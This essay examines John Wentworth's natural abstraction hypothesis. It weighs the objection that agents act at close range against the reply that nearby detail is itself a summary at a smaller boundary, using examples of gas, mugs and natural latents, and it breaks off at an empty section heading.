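# Nested summaries at many scales as a reply to the objection that agents act at close range

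## Summaries that survive distance, and the objection that agents act up close

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the physical world has short summaries that many different minds will come to use. The temperature of a gas and the position of a chair are both such summaries, because each replaces the motions of a vast number of particles with one number or a few. The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and has developed it in a long series of essays. It appeals to him partly because people have a better chance of understanding a machine whose concepts resemble their own. But most of the argument for it is about physics and would apply equally to animals or aliens.

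Wentworth's main argument is that noise destroys most information about a system before it travels far, so all distant observers end up with the same short summary. One objection is that agents act on things near them, where much more detail matters. Defenders can reply that this nearby detail is itself a summary of still finer detail, taken at a smaller boundary. Whether this reply saves the hypothesis depends on whether the summaries must be right for everyone regardless of scale, or only once somebody has fixed a scale.

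### The argument from locality

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Wentworth starts from the fact that things in our universe interact only with what is next to them. Because nothing travels faster than light, he says, a system can affect anything not adjacent to it in space and time only through whatever lies between.

Suppose someone tries to judge how hot a toaster is by measuring the air some distance away. The toaster warms the air touching it, that air warms the next layer, and so on out to the thermometer. Wentworth uses this example in *The Telephone Theorem* to separate two effects. The air gets cooler with distance in a predictable way, so anyone who knows the pattern can correct for it. Small air currents also change the reading at random, and nobody can correct for those changes.

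Random errors destroy a message over long distances because they compound. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes down a line of people, each of whom flips it by mistake one time in a hundred. After n people, the correlation between the original and the latest version is 0.98 to the power n. The message is right about 57 percent of the time after a hundred people and 50.002 percent of the time after five hundred, which is barely better than chance. A one percent error rate is good over a short line, but over a long one almost no information survives unless the error rate at each step is close to zero.

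*Natural Abstractions* (Erik, Leon and Lawrence, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, adds chaos to locality and noise. Chaos makes small errors grow so quickly that the "long" distances need only be moderately long. In the paper's example, a mouse running from a cat has no use for the motion of each hair on the cat, because those motions wash out before they affect the mouse in any way it could predict. It does need the cat's position and heading, as would a creature with different aims in the same room. This connects the physics to minds, because if the same few facts reach everyone at a distance, they all have those facts to build concepts from.

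### What counts as a summary

Let X be the detailed state of some system, such as the positions and velocities of all its particles. Choose a neighborhood, meaning the set of variables that count as near the system, and let Y stand for everything outside it. The edge of the neighborhood is its boundary, and whatever reaches Y from X has to cross it. A function f(X) is a summary of X, relative to that neighborhood, when

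P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

that is, when Y is independent of X given f(X). Someone who already knows f(X) cannot improve a prediction about distant things by learning the rest of X.

The complete state X passes this test trivially, so the interesting summary is the smallest one that passes. We construct it by grouping detailed states that lead to the same predictions about Y, and defining f(X) as the group that contains X. For an astronomer calculating the Sun's path, two versions of a distant star belong to the same group if they have the same total mass and center of mass, even if their matter is distributed differently.

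The star example comes from *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the early essay in Wentworth's series that sets out the definition. The essay also gives a version for planning, in which f(X) must preserve how deliberate changes to X affect Y. Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can forget the streets of the Bay Area and keep only the choice of highway and the rough hour of arrival. Any route with the same highway and arrival time leaves the same options open in Los Angeles.

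The essay doesn't specify which variables count as nearby. This may vary by application: the neighborhood might be a region of space, a stretch of time, or some other division of the system. The size of the neighborhood is the scale of the summary, and the equation yields no summary until someone or something chooses the neighborhood.

### The gas

The clearest case is a gas in a closed box, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) treats as canonical. Let X be the state of every molecule now and Y the state of every molecule a little later, so the distance between them is time. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, each with three coordinates of position and three of velocity. Any real observer starts with some uncertainty about the velocities, and each collision multiplies the uncertainty for the molecules involved, so the total grows exponentially. Before long, the only usable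 information left about the initial state is the quantities that collisions cannot change, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The summary f(X) therefore keeps only these three numbers, while X contains more than 10²⁴. The best possible forecast is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular speeds, for that energy, number and volume.

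This derivation doesn't depend on the observer's mind, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence all face the same exponential growth. Better instruments help less than one might expect, because the time before a detailed forecast fails grows only logarithmically with the precision of the starting data.

Wentworth calls the three-number summary a property of the physical gas. That seems right, but only after the short time has passed. Before a molecule has hit anything, its current position and velocity predict very well where it will go, and the summary omits both.

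### The Telephone Theorem and natural latents

The Telephone Theorem generalizes the gas example to any system surrounded by a series of nested boundaries, each enclosing the one before. M₀ is the state of the system, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the states of the successive boundaries. Information about M₀ cannot increase from one layer to the next or fall below zero, so it levels off, and far enough out, whatever remains must pass between layers almost without loss. Only a quantity that has nearly the same value on adjacent layers can carry information this way, so Wentworth concludes that anything propagating far must be approximately conserved.

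"Conserved" here covers more than quantities like energy. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, each with a small random error in length, throws the original away, cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. Individual strings drift further and further from the original length, but the average length in each generation hardly drifts, because each new round of errors averages out over twice as many strings. If a single cut has error variance s², the variance of the average grows by s²/2, then s²/4, then s²/8, and never exceeds s². The surviving information about the original length is spread across the whole generation.

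Natural latents, the newer formulation, also build on the idea of information spread over many copies. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies two conditions over the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system, both stated exactly in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). Mediation requires the parts to be independent of one another given the latent, as the rolls of a biased die are once one knows the bias. Redundancy requires each part alone to determine the latent, as any small patch in a picture of a bike may show the bike's color. In the approximate case, the uncertainty left in the latent after seeing one part, measured as an entropy, must not exceed some small ε.

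The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions over separate chunks of the gas. Each chunk has the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of another. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a similar example across time, in which average energy is the natural latent between the states of a gas at sufficiently separate moments. Wentworth and Lorell also derive a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be recoverable from another's.

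The definition no longer mentions distance, though the examples still do. Wentworth and Lorell specify that the chunks of gas are macroscopically separated. They need to be, because neighboring molecules in a real gas push and pull on each other, so their states share detail that the temperature does not capture.

### The mug

Someone across the room who wants to know whether a mug is on the table, or to steer a tray past it, needs its position and rough shape. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that about six numbers give the position of a solid object such as a water bottle, though it contains something like a mole of particles. Filan replied that one would also want to know whether the lid was open, and Wentworth agreed that this would add a few more numbers.

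Someone about to lift the mug needs to know many details that this short list leaves out. The width of the handle, the smoothness of the glaze and any water on the outside all affect the grip. The mug's weight also matters, and it depends on how full the mug is. A hairline crack where the handle joins the body could make the handle break off and spill the coffee. Very little of this information reaches the far side of the room. The crack is a fraction of a millimeter wide, and an ordinary observer at the far wall can learn almost nothing about it from the light and air in between.

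The close-range objection is that agents are normally in the position of the person at the handle, not the person at the wall. The argument from locality identifies the facts that survive at a distance, which explains why distant observers agree. But agents change the world by touching it, with hands or jaws or wheels, and whether a touch succeeds depends largely on facts that do not survive. The summaries that the argument shows to be shared are therefore not the ones agents need in order to act, and the argument gives no reason to expect agreement on the ones they do need.

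Differences between agents make this worse. A person grasping the handle needs to know how it will fit their hand. An ant climbing the side needs to know the texture of the glaze in finer detail than any hand can feel. Different details matter for each kind of contact, and nothing about the far wall implies that these details will be few or the same for every agent.

This form of the objection is a reconstruction, but several texts come close to it. The closest is a complaint by Erik and colleagues that the theorems concern infinite limits, while most interesting abstractions exist at finite distances. Their example is a rotating gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase any trace of it before it reached another galaxy. A theory that kept only what survives in the limit would omit the gear's speed, which is exactly the sort of concept it was meant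 to explain. The mug example extends the complaint to shorter distances, since information the hand needs is lost across the width of a room.

A reader's comment beneath *The Telephone Theorem* raises a related doubt about the proof. The proof fixes one end of the chain, M₀, as the thing to predict, and asks how well layers further and further out can predict it. The commenter writes that if someone instead wants to predict many different things far away, it is unclear whether any information about nearby things can be discarded. Mutual information is symmetric, so M₀ carries no more information about a remote layer than that layer carries about M₀, and only a limited amount of nearby information can help predict any single remote target. The doubt still applies when there are many targets, since each may require different nearby information.

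In the AXRP interview, Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that boundaries drawn outward along one beam may give a different abstraction from boundaries drawn along the other.

Small local details can also have effects farther away. A commenter on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* brings up row hammer, a fault in computer memory in which repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. Programmers can ordinarily ignore those charges. Similarly, people at the wall can't see the crack in the mug, but they can see the stain on the carpet after the handle snaps.

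Wentworth partly answers the objection by considering agents' goals. He told Filan that something that optimizes only a one-centimeter cube around itself is of little interest, and that the agents people care about are those that affect things far away. For such agents, the information that propagates is the information worth controlling. This is a good point about goals, but agents still have to act at close range to achieve them. A person who wants the mug on a shelf in another room has a goal that six numbers describe, but she still has to pick the mug up. Similarly, the driver on the road trip needs the details of the Bay Area streets that the planner could ignore.

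### Two kinds of independence from the observer

How much the objection refutes depends on which kind of observer-independence the hypothesis includes. Strong observer-independence means that one set of summaries is right for every observer, with no scale to specify. Conditional observer-independence is the weaker claim that once someone has specified a system and a scale, the physics determines the summary, whoever uses it.

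The gas example makes these two claims easy to confuse. For a well-sealed, insulated box, the useful summary is energy, particle number and volume whether one is looking a minute, an hour or a day ahead, so it is easy not to notice that one has specified an interval at all. For the mug, different summaries serve at the wall and at the handle, and neither is a mistake. If the objection is sound, strong observer-independence fails for mugs, but the conditional claim survives because the two people were asking about different neighborhoods. To damage the conditional claim, a critic would need two observers who share a system and a neighborhood but for whom different summaries are correct.

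Wentworth's writing gives some support to both the strong claim and the conditional one. In *The Telephone Theorem* he suggests that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", and that particular agents' concepts are estimates of parts of it. He says something similar in the comments under *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, where he argues that any environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, which highly capable agents can use nearly in full and weaker agents in part. That sounds like the strong claim. But if the set includes both the position of the mug and the grip of its handle, then each entry is a summary relative to some neighborhood, and we would expect such a set if the conditional claim were true.

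Neither claim implies that agents will use these summaries, and *Abstractions are not Natural* is largely about whether they will. One of its thought experiments looks at first like a counterexample to the conditional claim. Two programs play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. They see the grid in the same way and have the same limit on program length. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and would probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other scores points for a white outer rim and a black four-by-four middle, and would probably form the concepts "rim" and "middle". The two programs would therefore probably form different concepts of the same world at the same scale.

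The grid, however, has no noise, and nothing on it is far from anything else. Both programs always see all 36 pixels. The physics discards no information, so the goals alone determine what is selected, and the argument from locality doesn't apply. A mug lies somewhere between the grid and the gas. Even at the handle, noise has already removed a lot of information, since the jiggling of single atoms in the glaze makes no predictable difference to anyone's grip. Far more information remains there than reaches the wall, but far less than the full state of the mug. The nesting reply is that this remainder is itself a natural summary, relative to a smaller neighborhood.

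## The reply that nearby detail is itself a summary at a smaller boundary

Anything a person can feel at the handle of a mug has already passed through glaze, perhaps a film of water, and skin. The nesting reply rests on the fact that the argument from locality applies to those layers just as it applies to the air in the room.

In its strongest form, the reply holds that physics fixes a short summary at every boundary, however small, and that anyone can compute the summary at a larger boundary from the one at a smaller boundary. The second claim has a short proof, but there is no such proof that the summaries are short, which the reply requires.

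### The mug at three boundaries

Let X be the state of every atom in a mug of coffee, and suppose "far away" means at the far wall or beyond. The summary then includes the mug's position, outline and color, and perhaps the fact that it is steaming. It leaves out the mug's weight, the feel of the glaze and the crack in the handle.

If the boundary moves in to a millimeter from the mug's surface, the approaching hand is outside it. The wall is outside too, so the summary must still keep everything it kept before. It must also keep the mug's balance and warmth, and everything that affects the grip, including the crack. It drops mostly molecular detail. Whether a finger slips depends on an enormous number of molecules where skin meets glaze, but their combined effect is little more than how hard one can pull before the finger slides. The hand has no use for some of this summary, such as the mug's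 color, but the reply requires only that the summary include whatever the hand does use.

For a still smaller boundary, let X be a patch of glaze one millimeter square and a tenth of a millimeter deep, which contains nearly 10¹⁹ atoms. Let "far away" begin a hundredth of a millimeter from the patch, so that most of the mug is now outside. The patch affects an ant's foot, the ridges of a fingertip and the neighboring glaze through its surface relief, its temperature and stiffness, and any crack that runs through it. If relief finer than a hundredth of a millimeter makes no difference at that distance, a height map at that spacing is enough, and it has 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers. Each atom vibrates about ten trillion times a second, but those vibrations affect the surroundings only on average, as heat.

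The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, and a real patch might need ten or a hundred times as many. Either way, the hand needs a lot of detail by the standards of the room, but very little compared with the detail in 10¹⁹ atoms.

### Cats, genomes and chunks of different sizes

The nesting reply is a reconstruction, like the objection it answers. Wentworth comes nearest to stating it in a comment under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a short essay on when one agent's latents must be expressible in terms of another's. A commenter called tailcalled had suggested that real agents end up with "a fractal of latents" to cope with the world's complexity, and that anyone who wants to communicate with such an agent should ignore nearly all of them. Tailcalled complained that the theory of natural latents does not focus on the few that matter.

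Wentworth replied that different latents are natural over different chunks of the world, some much bigger than others. The features common to cats are spread over all the cats on Earth, while the specifics of one cat's genome are spread only over that cat's cells, a far smaller region of space and time. A latent spread over more of spacetime is more likely to matter to any particular agent or decision, so Wentworth would start by assuming that the common features matter more. Other information about the agent can override this assumption, such as knowing that the agent will often be near that particular cat.

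Wentworth counts the genome of a single cat as natural in the same sense as the features of all cats, which supports the main point of the nesting reply. His rule about size concerns a separate question, how much attention an agent should pay to each latent. The rule gives little help against the close-range objection, because it makes an exception for nearby things and an agent about to touch something is always near it. It also did not satisfy tailcalled, who gave the example of a mouse that has to avoid the cat every time and doubted that what cats have in common is what matters most about them.

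Wentworth and Lorell similarly separate the general properties of dogs from the details of any one dog. The general properties are a natural latent between individual dogs. Each dog also has its own latents, such as the color of its fur, which most patches of its coat reveal.

In another exchange, Wentworth answered the objection that information which survives over a distance describes only how things look from outside. On that view, an iron nail and an alloy nail of the same color and weight would fall under a single concept, whatever they were like inside. Wentworth replied with the example of the DNA sequence shared by trees of the same species. The sequence is inside the trees and mostly invisible from outside, but many trees that are far apart carry roughly the same one. On a smaller scale, many cells within one tree carry copies of it. Wentworth added that even the sequence of a single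 strand of DNA could be a natural abstraction if it persists for a long time.

The sequence gets from the inside of one tree to the inside of another through a line of ancestors, so the distance it crosses is largely a distance in time. This helps the nesting reply, because many close-range facts about objects also last. Information about the crack in the mug's handle never reaches the far wall, but the crack will still be there tomorrow, after each atom around it has vibrated about 10¹⁸ times. Like the single strand, the crack carries information from one state of the mug to a much later one. Someone who notices the crack in the morning can use that information in the evening, when the atoms' morning positions will be of no use to her.

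People can also have the concept of such a variable without knowing its value. Wentworth points out that long before anyone could sequence DNA, biologists inferred that something must carry the information that makes trees of a species so alike. Similarly, a person at the far wall can know what a cracked handle is without knowing whether this mug has one.

### Why the summaries nest

Let Y_r be everything farther than r from the mug, and let f_r(X) be the smallest summary of X for Y_r. This summary groups together the states of X that lead to the same predictions about Y_r.

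Now choose a larger distance s. Everything farther than s is also farther than r, so Y_s is part of Y_r. If two states lead to the same predictions about the whole of Y_r, they lead to the same predictions about any part of it, including Y_s. Each group under f_r therefore lies inside a single group under f_s, and anyone who knows f_r(X) can work out f_s(X):

f_s(X) = g(f_r(X)), for some function g.

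The same holds for any series of distances, so each summary determines the next one out, as a street address determines a city and the city determines a country. The person at the handle could in principle tell the person at the wall everything in the wall's summary, but the person at the wall could not do the same for the handle's summary wherever the groups have merged.

This proof uses no physics. It would hold in a world with no noise, where the summaries might never get shorter. A lemma in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* helps to locate where they can. It concerns a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ in which M₂ depends on M₀ only through M₁, and each variable has finitely many values. M₁ and M₂ carry equal information about M₀ exactly when any two of their values that can occur together give the same probabilities for M₀. Here X, Y_r and Y_s take the place of M₀, M₁ and M₂. If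 Y_s carries as much information about X as Y_r does, the things between the two distances add no information about X to what Y_s carries, and f_r and f_s sort the states of X into identical groups. The groups can therefore merge between two distances only if information about X is lost between them.

So far the system has stayed the same while the boundary moved outward. Going from a patch of glaze to the whole handle also enlarges the system, and this needs a separate argument. Let A be the patch, B the shell of material added around it, and Y everything outside both. Suppose there is no gap around A, so that "outside A" means B and Y together. The summary f(A) then preserves everything A implies about B and Y jointly, and

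P(Y | A, B) = P(B, Y | A) / P(B | A) = P(B, Y | f(A)) / P(B | f(A)) = P(Y | f(A), B).

The distribution of Y depends on the patch A only through its summary f(A), so one can compute the summary of the enlarged region from f(A) and B without going back to the atoms in A. Repeating this step gives a summary of the handle, then of the mug, then of the table with the mug on it.

The condition about the gap is necessary. Suppose A and B are fair coins under separate cups, and someone across the room gets a message with only whether they match. If B counts as part of A's neighborhood, A's summary doesn't have to predict it. A alone gives no information about the message, so its summary is empty. But once B joins the system, A matters, because the two coins together determine the message. With no gap, A's summary would have had to predict B and the message jointly, so it would have kept how A landed.

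Natural latents also nest if the broader latent can be recovered from small enough parts. Let λ be a latent that makes two parts of one cat independent of each other, as its genome roughly does for the DNA in two of its cells. Let Λ be a latent over all cats that can be recovered from either of those parts. Since the parts are independent given λ and each determines Λ, Λ must be independent of itself given λ, which is possible only if λ fixes its value. So the latent over all cats is a function of the latent over one cat. In practice this is only approximate, because one genome is not enough to tell which of its letters are peculiar to that cat. Wentworth wrote about the trees that a moderate-sized sample is enough to estimate the shared sequence pretty well.

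### Small losses at successive boundaries

Exact summaries keep too much detail in a noisy world. In the line of people who pass on a yes-or-no message, even the five-hundredth person can guess the original very slightly better than chance. The exact summary therefore still keeps the original message, although that person has only about a billionth of a bit of information about it. A useful summary has to drop differences this small, so anyone who makes the nesting reply needs some assurance that the omissions do not add up over many boundaries.

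Write I(U; V | W) for the information, in bits, that U gives about V to someone who already knows W. Let R be the full state of the old region, S its approximate summary, B the new shell, Y everything outside, and S′ the new summary, computed from S and B. The information about Y that S′ has lost is

I(R, B; Y | S′) = I(R; Y | S, B) + I(S, B; Y | S′).

The rightmost term is the new loss, from replacing S and B with S′. The term before it comes from earlier steps and cannot exceed I(R; B, Y | S), the whole earlier loss when B still counted as outside. The total loss is therefore at most the old loss plus the new one. Twenty steps that each lose 0.01 bits lose at most 0.2 bits in total. They may lose less, because some of the information that earlier summaries dropped was relevant only to a shell that now lies inside the region.

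The bound applies to a chain in which each summary is made from the last. Approximate summaries chosen separately for each distance need not nest. For example, lengths of 2 and 4 millimeters both round to 3 if we round to the nearest multiple of 3, but they round to 0 and 5 if we round to the nearest multiple of 5, so the second rounding cannot be computed from the first. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance as well as a scale, and different choices can give summaries that do not fit together.

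A summary's average loss in bits can also be small even when it omits a fact that matters a great deal. Suppose one mug in a thousand has a cracked handle. A summary that never mentions cracks then loses at most 0.011 bits on average, but an agent that relies on it may spill the coffee when it lifts a cracked mug. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, which also measures its approximations in bits, mentions a related weakness called the tiny mixtures problem, in which arguably small differences between two agents' predictions can sometimes allow large failures in the theorems. So the bound on accumulated loss is reassuring for routine predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that a summary at the handle will include the fact that the next action depends on.

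### Whether the reply is empty

The definition guarantees that a smallest summary exists at every boundary, but that summary can be the complete state. For example, the summary for a single gas molecule and its immediate surroundings has to include the molecule's exact position and velocity. A critic can therefore say that the nesting reply is true but trivial, because nearby detail is a summary of finer detail only in the sense that everything is a summary of itself. One could then defend any concept as "natural" by drawing the boundary close enough.

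In a simple model, space consists of small cells, and at any one moment each cell depends directly only on the cells that share a face with it. The outermost layer of a cube of these cells screens off the interior, so the state of that layer is always a sufficient summary for everything outside. In a cube with 1,000 cells on each side, the layer contains 0.6 percent of the cells. With 10 on each side it contains 49 percent, and with 3 on each side it contains 26 of the 27. Locality alone therefore guarantees a large saving for large regions and almost none for small ones. The map of the glaze grows in a similar way, from 10,000 numbers at a spacing of a hundredth of a millimeter to a trillion at a spacing of a nanometer.

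The reply therefore has content only if it claims that the summaries are short at the boundaries where agents work. "Short" must mean short relative to what the summary replaces. A cat's genome is billions of letters long, far longer than the six numbers that locate a mug, but it is tiny compared with a description of every molecule in the cat. By this standard, the summary at the handle is short. The claim fails at the scale of single molecules, but this barely weakens the hypothesis, because hands and paws don't work at that scale.

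The Telephone Theorem doesn't supply the missing claim, because it puts no general limit on how much information can pass from layer to layer almost without loss. A glass fiber carrying thousands of films satisfies the theorem. Erik and colleagues said that several of Wentworth's claims lacked theoretical support, and he basically agreed. He wrote that intuitions from physics had led him for a while to assume that deterministic constraints (the quantities that pass unchanged from layer to layer) imply low dimension in practice. In hindsight he called this "arguably not true in general at all."

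He had never had a proof of it. When he published the theorem, he told a commenter that he hoped to find simple, common conditions that would limit the dimension of long-range correlations. He wanted to then apply a generalized form of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which starts from a short summary and infers what kind of probability distribution the system must have. That theorem assumes the summary is short, so it can't be used to prove it. He also conceded to Erik and colleagues that the case of finite distances, which includes every case of a hand touching a mug, had turned out harder than he expected.

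In his slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he is more careful on this point. He presents it as an empirical finding that people can pick chunks of the world whose summaries are low-dimensional compared with the world itself, and adds that something like this has to be true pretty often for science to work as it does. One slide lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how much of the shared variation lies along each independent direction. They start at 598,000 and fall to 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so a single direction accounts for more than 99.9 percent of their sum. This is a striking example of a short summary, but his claim is about chunks that somebody has picked, and the nesting reply needs short summaries for the chunks that agents happen to touch.

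The success of science is decent evidence that such chunks are common, and everyday handling of objects is further evidence. Engineers predict whether a grip will hold from a coefficient of friction, a weight and a few measurements of shape, and they would fail constantly if the answer usually depended on thousands of independent details. This evidence concerns ordinary materials at familiar sizes, so it supports the reply much better for the handle than as a claim about every boundary, however small.

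The stricter definition of a natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell state it, keeps the reply from being trivial, because some systems have no natural latent. Suppose two neighboring atoms in a magnet each point up or down with equal probability, and point the same way 90 percent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only variable that either atom determines exactly is a constant. A constant doesn't make the atoms independent, because they still share 0.53 bits of information. Using the direction of one atom as the latent makes them independent, but the other atom leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that direction. Neither choice comes close to meeting both conditions. By contrast, the direction of a large magnetized block can be determined from any sizable piece, and once that direction is known, widely separated pieces are nearly independent.

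## The view that choosing a scale brings the observer back in

The nesting reply gives a summary for every boundary but leaves open which boundary to use. Relativists hold that an agent's body, senses and aims settle this, so a summary is natural only for a particular agent. They accept that the world is regular but deny that its regularities single out one description before anyone has specified what they can detect or what they want to predict.

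Martín Soto, who also works on AI safety, argued for this view in a 2024 conversation with Wentworth, who ended up agreeing with a good part of it.

### An agent that cares about one particle

Soto began by asking whether anyone had written about the idea that natural abstractions depend on goals. He suggested that pressure is useful to people because they are large-scale patterns themselves and care about other large-scale patterns. Pressure would not be a useful abstraction for an agent that cared about the exact position of one particle.

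Wentworth disagreed. He said that the usual summary of the gas (here pressure, volume and temperature) still applies if the agent wants to predict where the particle will be somewhat later, because the particle's position is part of the later state that the gas summary covers. He allowed an exception for an agent that cares only about, say, the tenth most significant bit of the position. No data will improve that agent's guess, so an empty summary is enough and the agent needs no abstractions.

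Soto disagreed with this. He distinguished microstates, which specify every particle exactly, from macrostates, which are groups of microstates that someone treats as the same. Sorting the microstates by pressure gives one partition, or division into non-overlapping groups, and sorting them by the chosen particle's location gives another. Knowing the pressure gives essentially no information about the particle's location, so tracking pressure won't help this agent.

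The two were applying different standards. Wentworth's definition requires a summary to include everything useful but allows it to include useless information too. In a known box at equilibrium, if we ignore gravity, the particle is equally likely to be anywhere, whatever the pressure and temperature. Wentworth's three numbers therefore pass his test, but so would an empty summary. His loophole applies to the particle's whole position, not just its tenth bit.

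Wentworth's next, stronger answer was that, roughly speaking, "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track." An agent's observations determine which states it can tell apart. Their limited precision already restricts the agent to pressure, volume and temperature, and it can only choose to discard more information. It can't track individual particles instead, because their motion is chaotic. In ordinary air, a molecule travels about 70 nanometers between collisions, roughly 200 times its own width, and each collision multiplies an error in its path by a few hundred. An error the width of a proton grows to the width of a molecule within two or three collisions, in less than a nanosecond.

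Soto then restated the position using S, the set of partitions that an agent's senses allow it to track. The agent can choose only what to discard from S, and pressure, volume and temperature are natural for it because they retain almost all the information in S. An agent with different senses would have a different S, and so possibly different summaries. An agent can't track something it can't deduce from S, even if it wants to, though Soto expected evolution to produce agents whose goals mostly lie within S. He asked whether Wentworth disagreed with any of this, and Wentworth replied that it all sounded right.

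### What Wentworth conceded

Wentworth agreed that different sensors can lead to different summaries. He also accepted that summaries could depend on the agent's goals, but only as a possibility, which is how Soto had raised it. This dependence arises if one defines a summary relative to a particular variable the agent wants to predict, instead of everything the agent can track. Soto later added that it is "not quite true" that pressure will always be useful because of some fundamental statistical property of reality, but Wentworth's agreement doesn't extend to this broader conclusion.

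The concession is enough to rule out strong observer-independence, but its practical effect varies a lot between cases. Neon, for example, is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, neon-20 and neon-22. In a sealed box, the number of atoms of each stays constant, however often they collide. An observer who can't tell the isotopes apart has only the total count, while an observer with a mass spectrometer has a count for each isotope and can add them to get the total. The sensors determine how many of these lasting facts each observer has, but the two summaries are compatible.

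Other differences between sensors don't fit into a series like this. *Abstractions are not Natural* compares two systems that are alike except that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white camera, so only one of them forms the concept "blue". The essay also imagines a person whose only sense is smell. Vinegar and water look the same but smell different, while a red cup and a blue cup smell the same but look different, so a summary based on either sense can't be computed from a summary based on the other. The nesting proof orders summaries by distance but doesn't order the senses.

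Wentworth replied to that essay that sufficiently capable agents can converge even with different sensors. His reply is about what agents can eventually learn, and it doesn't withdraw his concession about what a given set of sensors selects.

### The charge of circularity

Soto makes a more general objection in his essay *Why does generalization work?* He argues that the microstates alone give no reason to prefer pressure to any other way of grouping them. People may call pressure natural because they can derive it easily from temperature, or because it helps them predict whether a person can survive in a room, but these reasons matter only to someone who already tracks temperature or cares about survival.

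Soto explains our preference by saying that people and pressure belong to the same "partitional language". A living human body is itself a macrostate, since a vast number of arrangements of its particles count as the same living person. That macrostate shares a lot of information with pressure, which is why pressure is easy for us to track and can kill us. The exact position of an electron is hard to track, and for the same reason it very rarely affects whether anyone lives. Any lasting pattern that could observe the world would therefore find it regular, because it would notice the regularities expressed in its own partitional language. He suggests that a universe that looks random to us might be full of patterns that another kind of observer could recognize.

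Soto thinks a simple counting argument shows that someone still has to choose which variable to predict, even if pressure helps to predict a great many. With four microstates, numbered 1 to 4, let partition A group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and let partition B group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Swapping the labels 2 and 3 turns A into B, and it also turns every partition that A helps to predict into one that B helps to predict, so A and B help to predict equally many partitions. The same argument works for any two partitions whose groups have the same sizes. If every target counts equally, pressure is therefore no better than a partition that shuffles the microstates among groups of the same sizes.

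This is a good argument against counting targets, but we can also test a partition by how well it predicts its own future, which doesn't require choosing another target. A commenter on Soto's essay points toward this test, noting that the need to persist over time must place many constraints on which partitional languages can work. For a gas, the constraint is severe. Suppose the gas is ergodic, which means that over a long time it visits every region of the states available at its energy, in proportion to the region's size. Then, with the box and the number of particles fixed, any quantity that never changes must be a function of the energy, apart from exceptions of probability zero, so grouping the states differently can't produce a conserved quantity independent of energy. In a ten-centimeter box of still air, we can't predict even which half a particle will be in after a few minutes.

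Persistence alone still doesn't select a single description. Another commenter asked Soto for a mathematical universe in which two unrelated sets of patterns exist on the same substrate, excluding the trivial case where the underlying state splits into two independent parts. Soto replied that one can't fully exclude that case, because the example needs independence, and he called his own point "at its heart, trivial." Radio is close to what he had in mind. Two stations on different frequencies share the same electromagnetic field in a room, and a listener tuned to one learns nothing about the other's program. Both signals persist, and the listener chooses between them only according to their own interests.

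### Whether the world limits the maps

A commenter on the conversation argued that the world constrains what our abstractions can be like, and objected that people who notice that macrostates depend on our senses sometimes conclude that the world permits any abstraction. Someone could define the "center point of America" as the point with half the population on either side, but it would be a poor concept because so little else depends on it. Much more depends on pressure, and almost any mind that tried to model the world would probably arrive at it.

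Soto answered that nobody denies the territory shapes the maps. It might shape them so strongly that all observers converge, but he thought this needed further argument, since two very different kinds of map could conceivably work well in the same territory. He also thought that "reach" brought back the circularity, because it means usefulness for affecting other things that someone has already singled out.

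A reply under *Why does generalization work?* gives a more concrete reason to expect constraint, which is that some concepts take more bits to encode than others. If visible light runs from 400 to 800 nanometers and "red" covers 600 to 800, an observer can rely on averages and rough measurements. If "red" were instead a scattered set of wavelengths such as 402, 505 and 780, averages would be useless and the observer would need more precise measurements, which use more bits and therefore more physical resources. If we divide the range into 400 steps of one nanometer, specifying a continuous band by its ends takes about 16 bits, while specifying an arbitrary set of 200 steps takes about 395.

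Those figures depend on listing wavelengths in their usual order. In a language that lists them in a scrambled order, the scattered set could have the shorter description. The commenter anticipated this and asked why anyone would see light that way. Optics gives a reason to doubt that anyone would. A prism bends neighboring wavelengths by nearly equal angles, and their photons have nearly equal energies, so any detector made of ordinary matter will tend to respond to them alike. The usual order comes from how light interacts with matter, and every eye relies on that interaction.

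The choice of starting variables raises similar questions. A commenter on Soto's essay brought up a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, that good categories surround dense clusters of things in a space of properties. Soto responded that someone has to choose the properties first. That choice can matter. If cubes have edge lengths spread evenly from zero to ten centimeters, they show no cluster by edge length, but 79 percent of them fall in the lower half of the range of volumes.

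Erik and colleagues had already raised this problem with Wentworth, pointing out that his definitions depend on the choice of variables. He replied that local causal structure very strongly favors one way of dividing up the world. For example, he said it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and an evolving agent's senses won't generally mix them either. One of the review's authors was tentatively skeptical, because physicists reasonably describe many particles by their center of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and the center of mass depends on all the particles at once. Locality therefore rules out many absurd descriptions but still leaves more than one.

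### Whether coarse-graining is free

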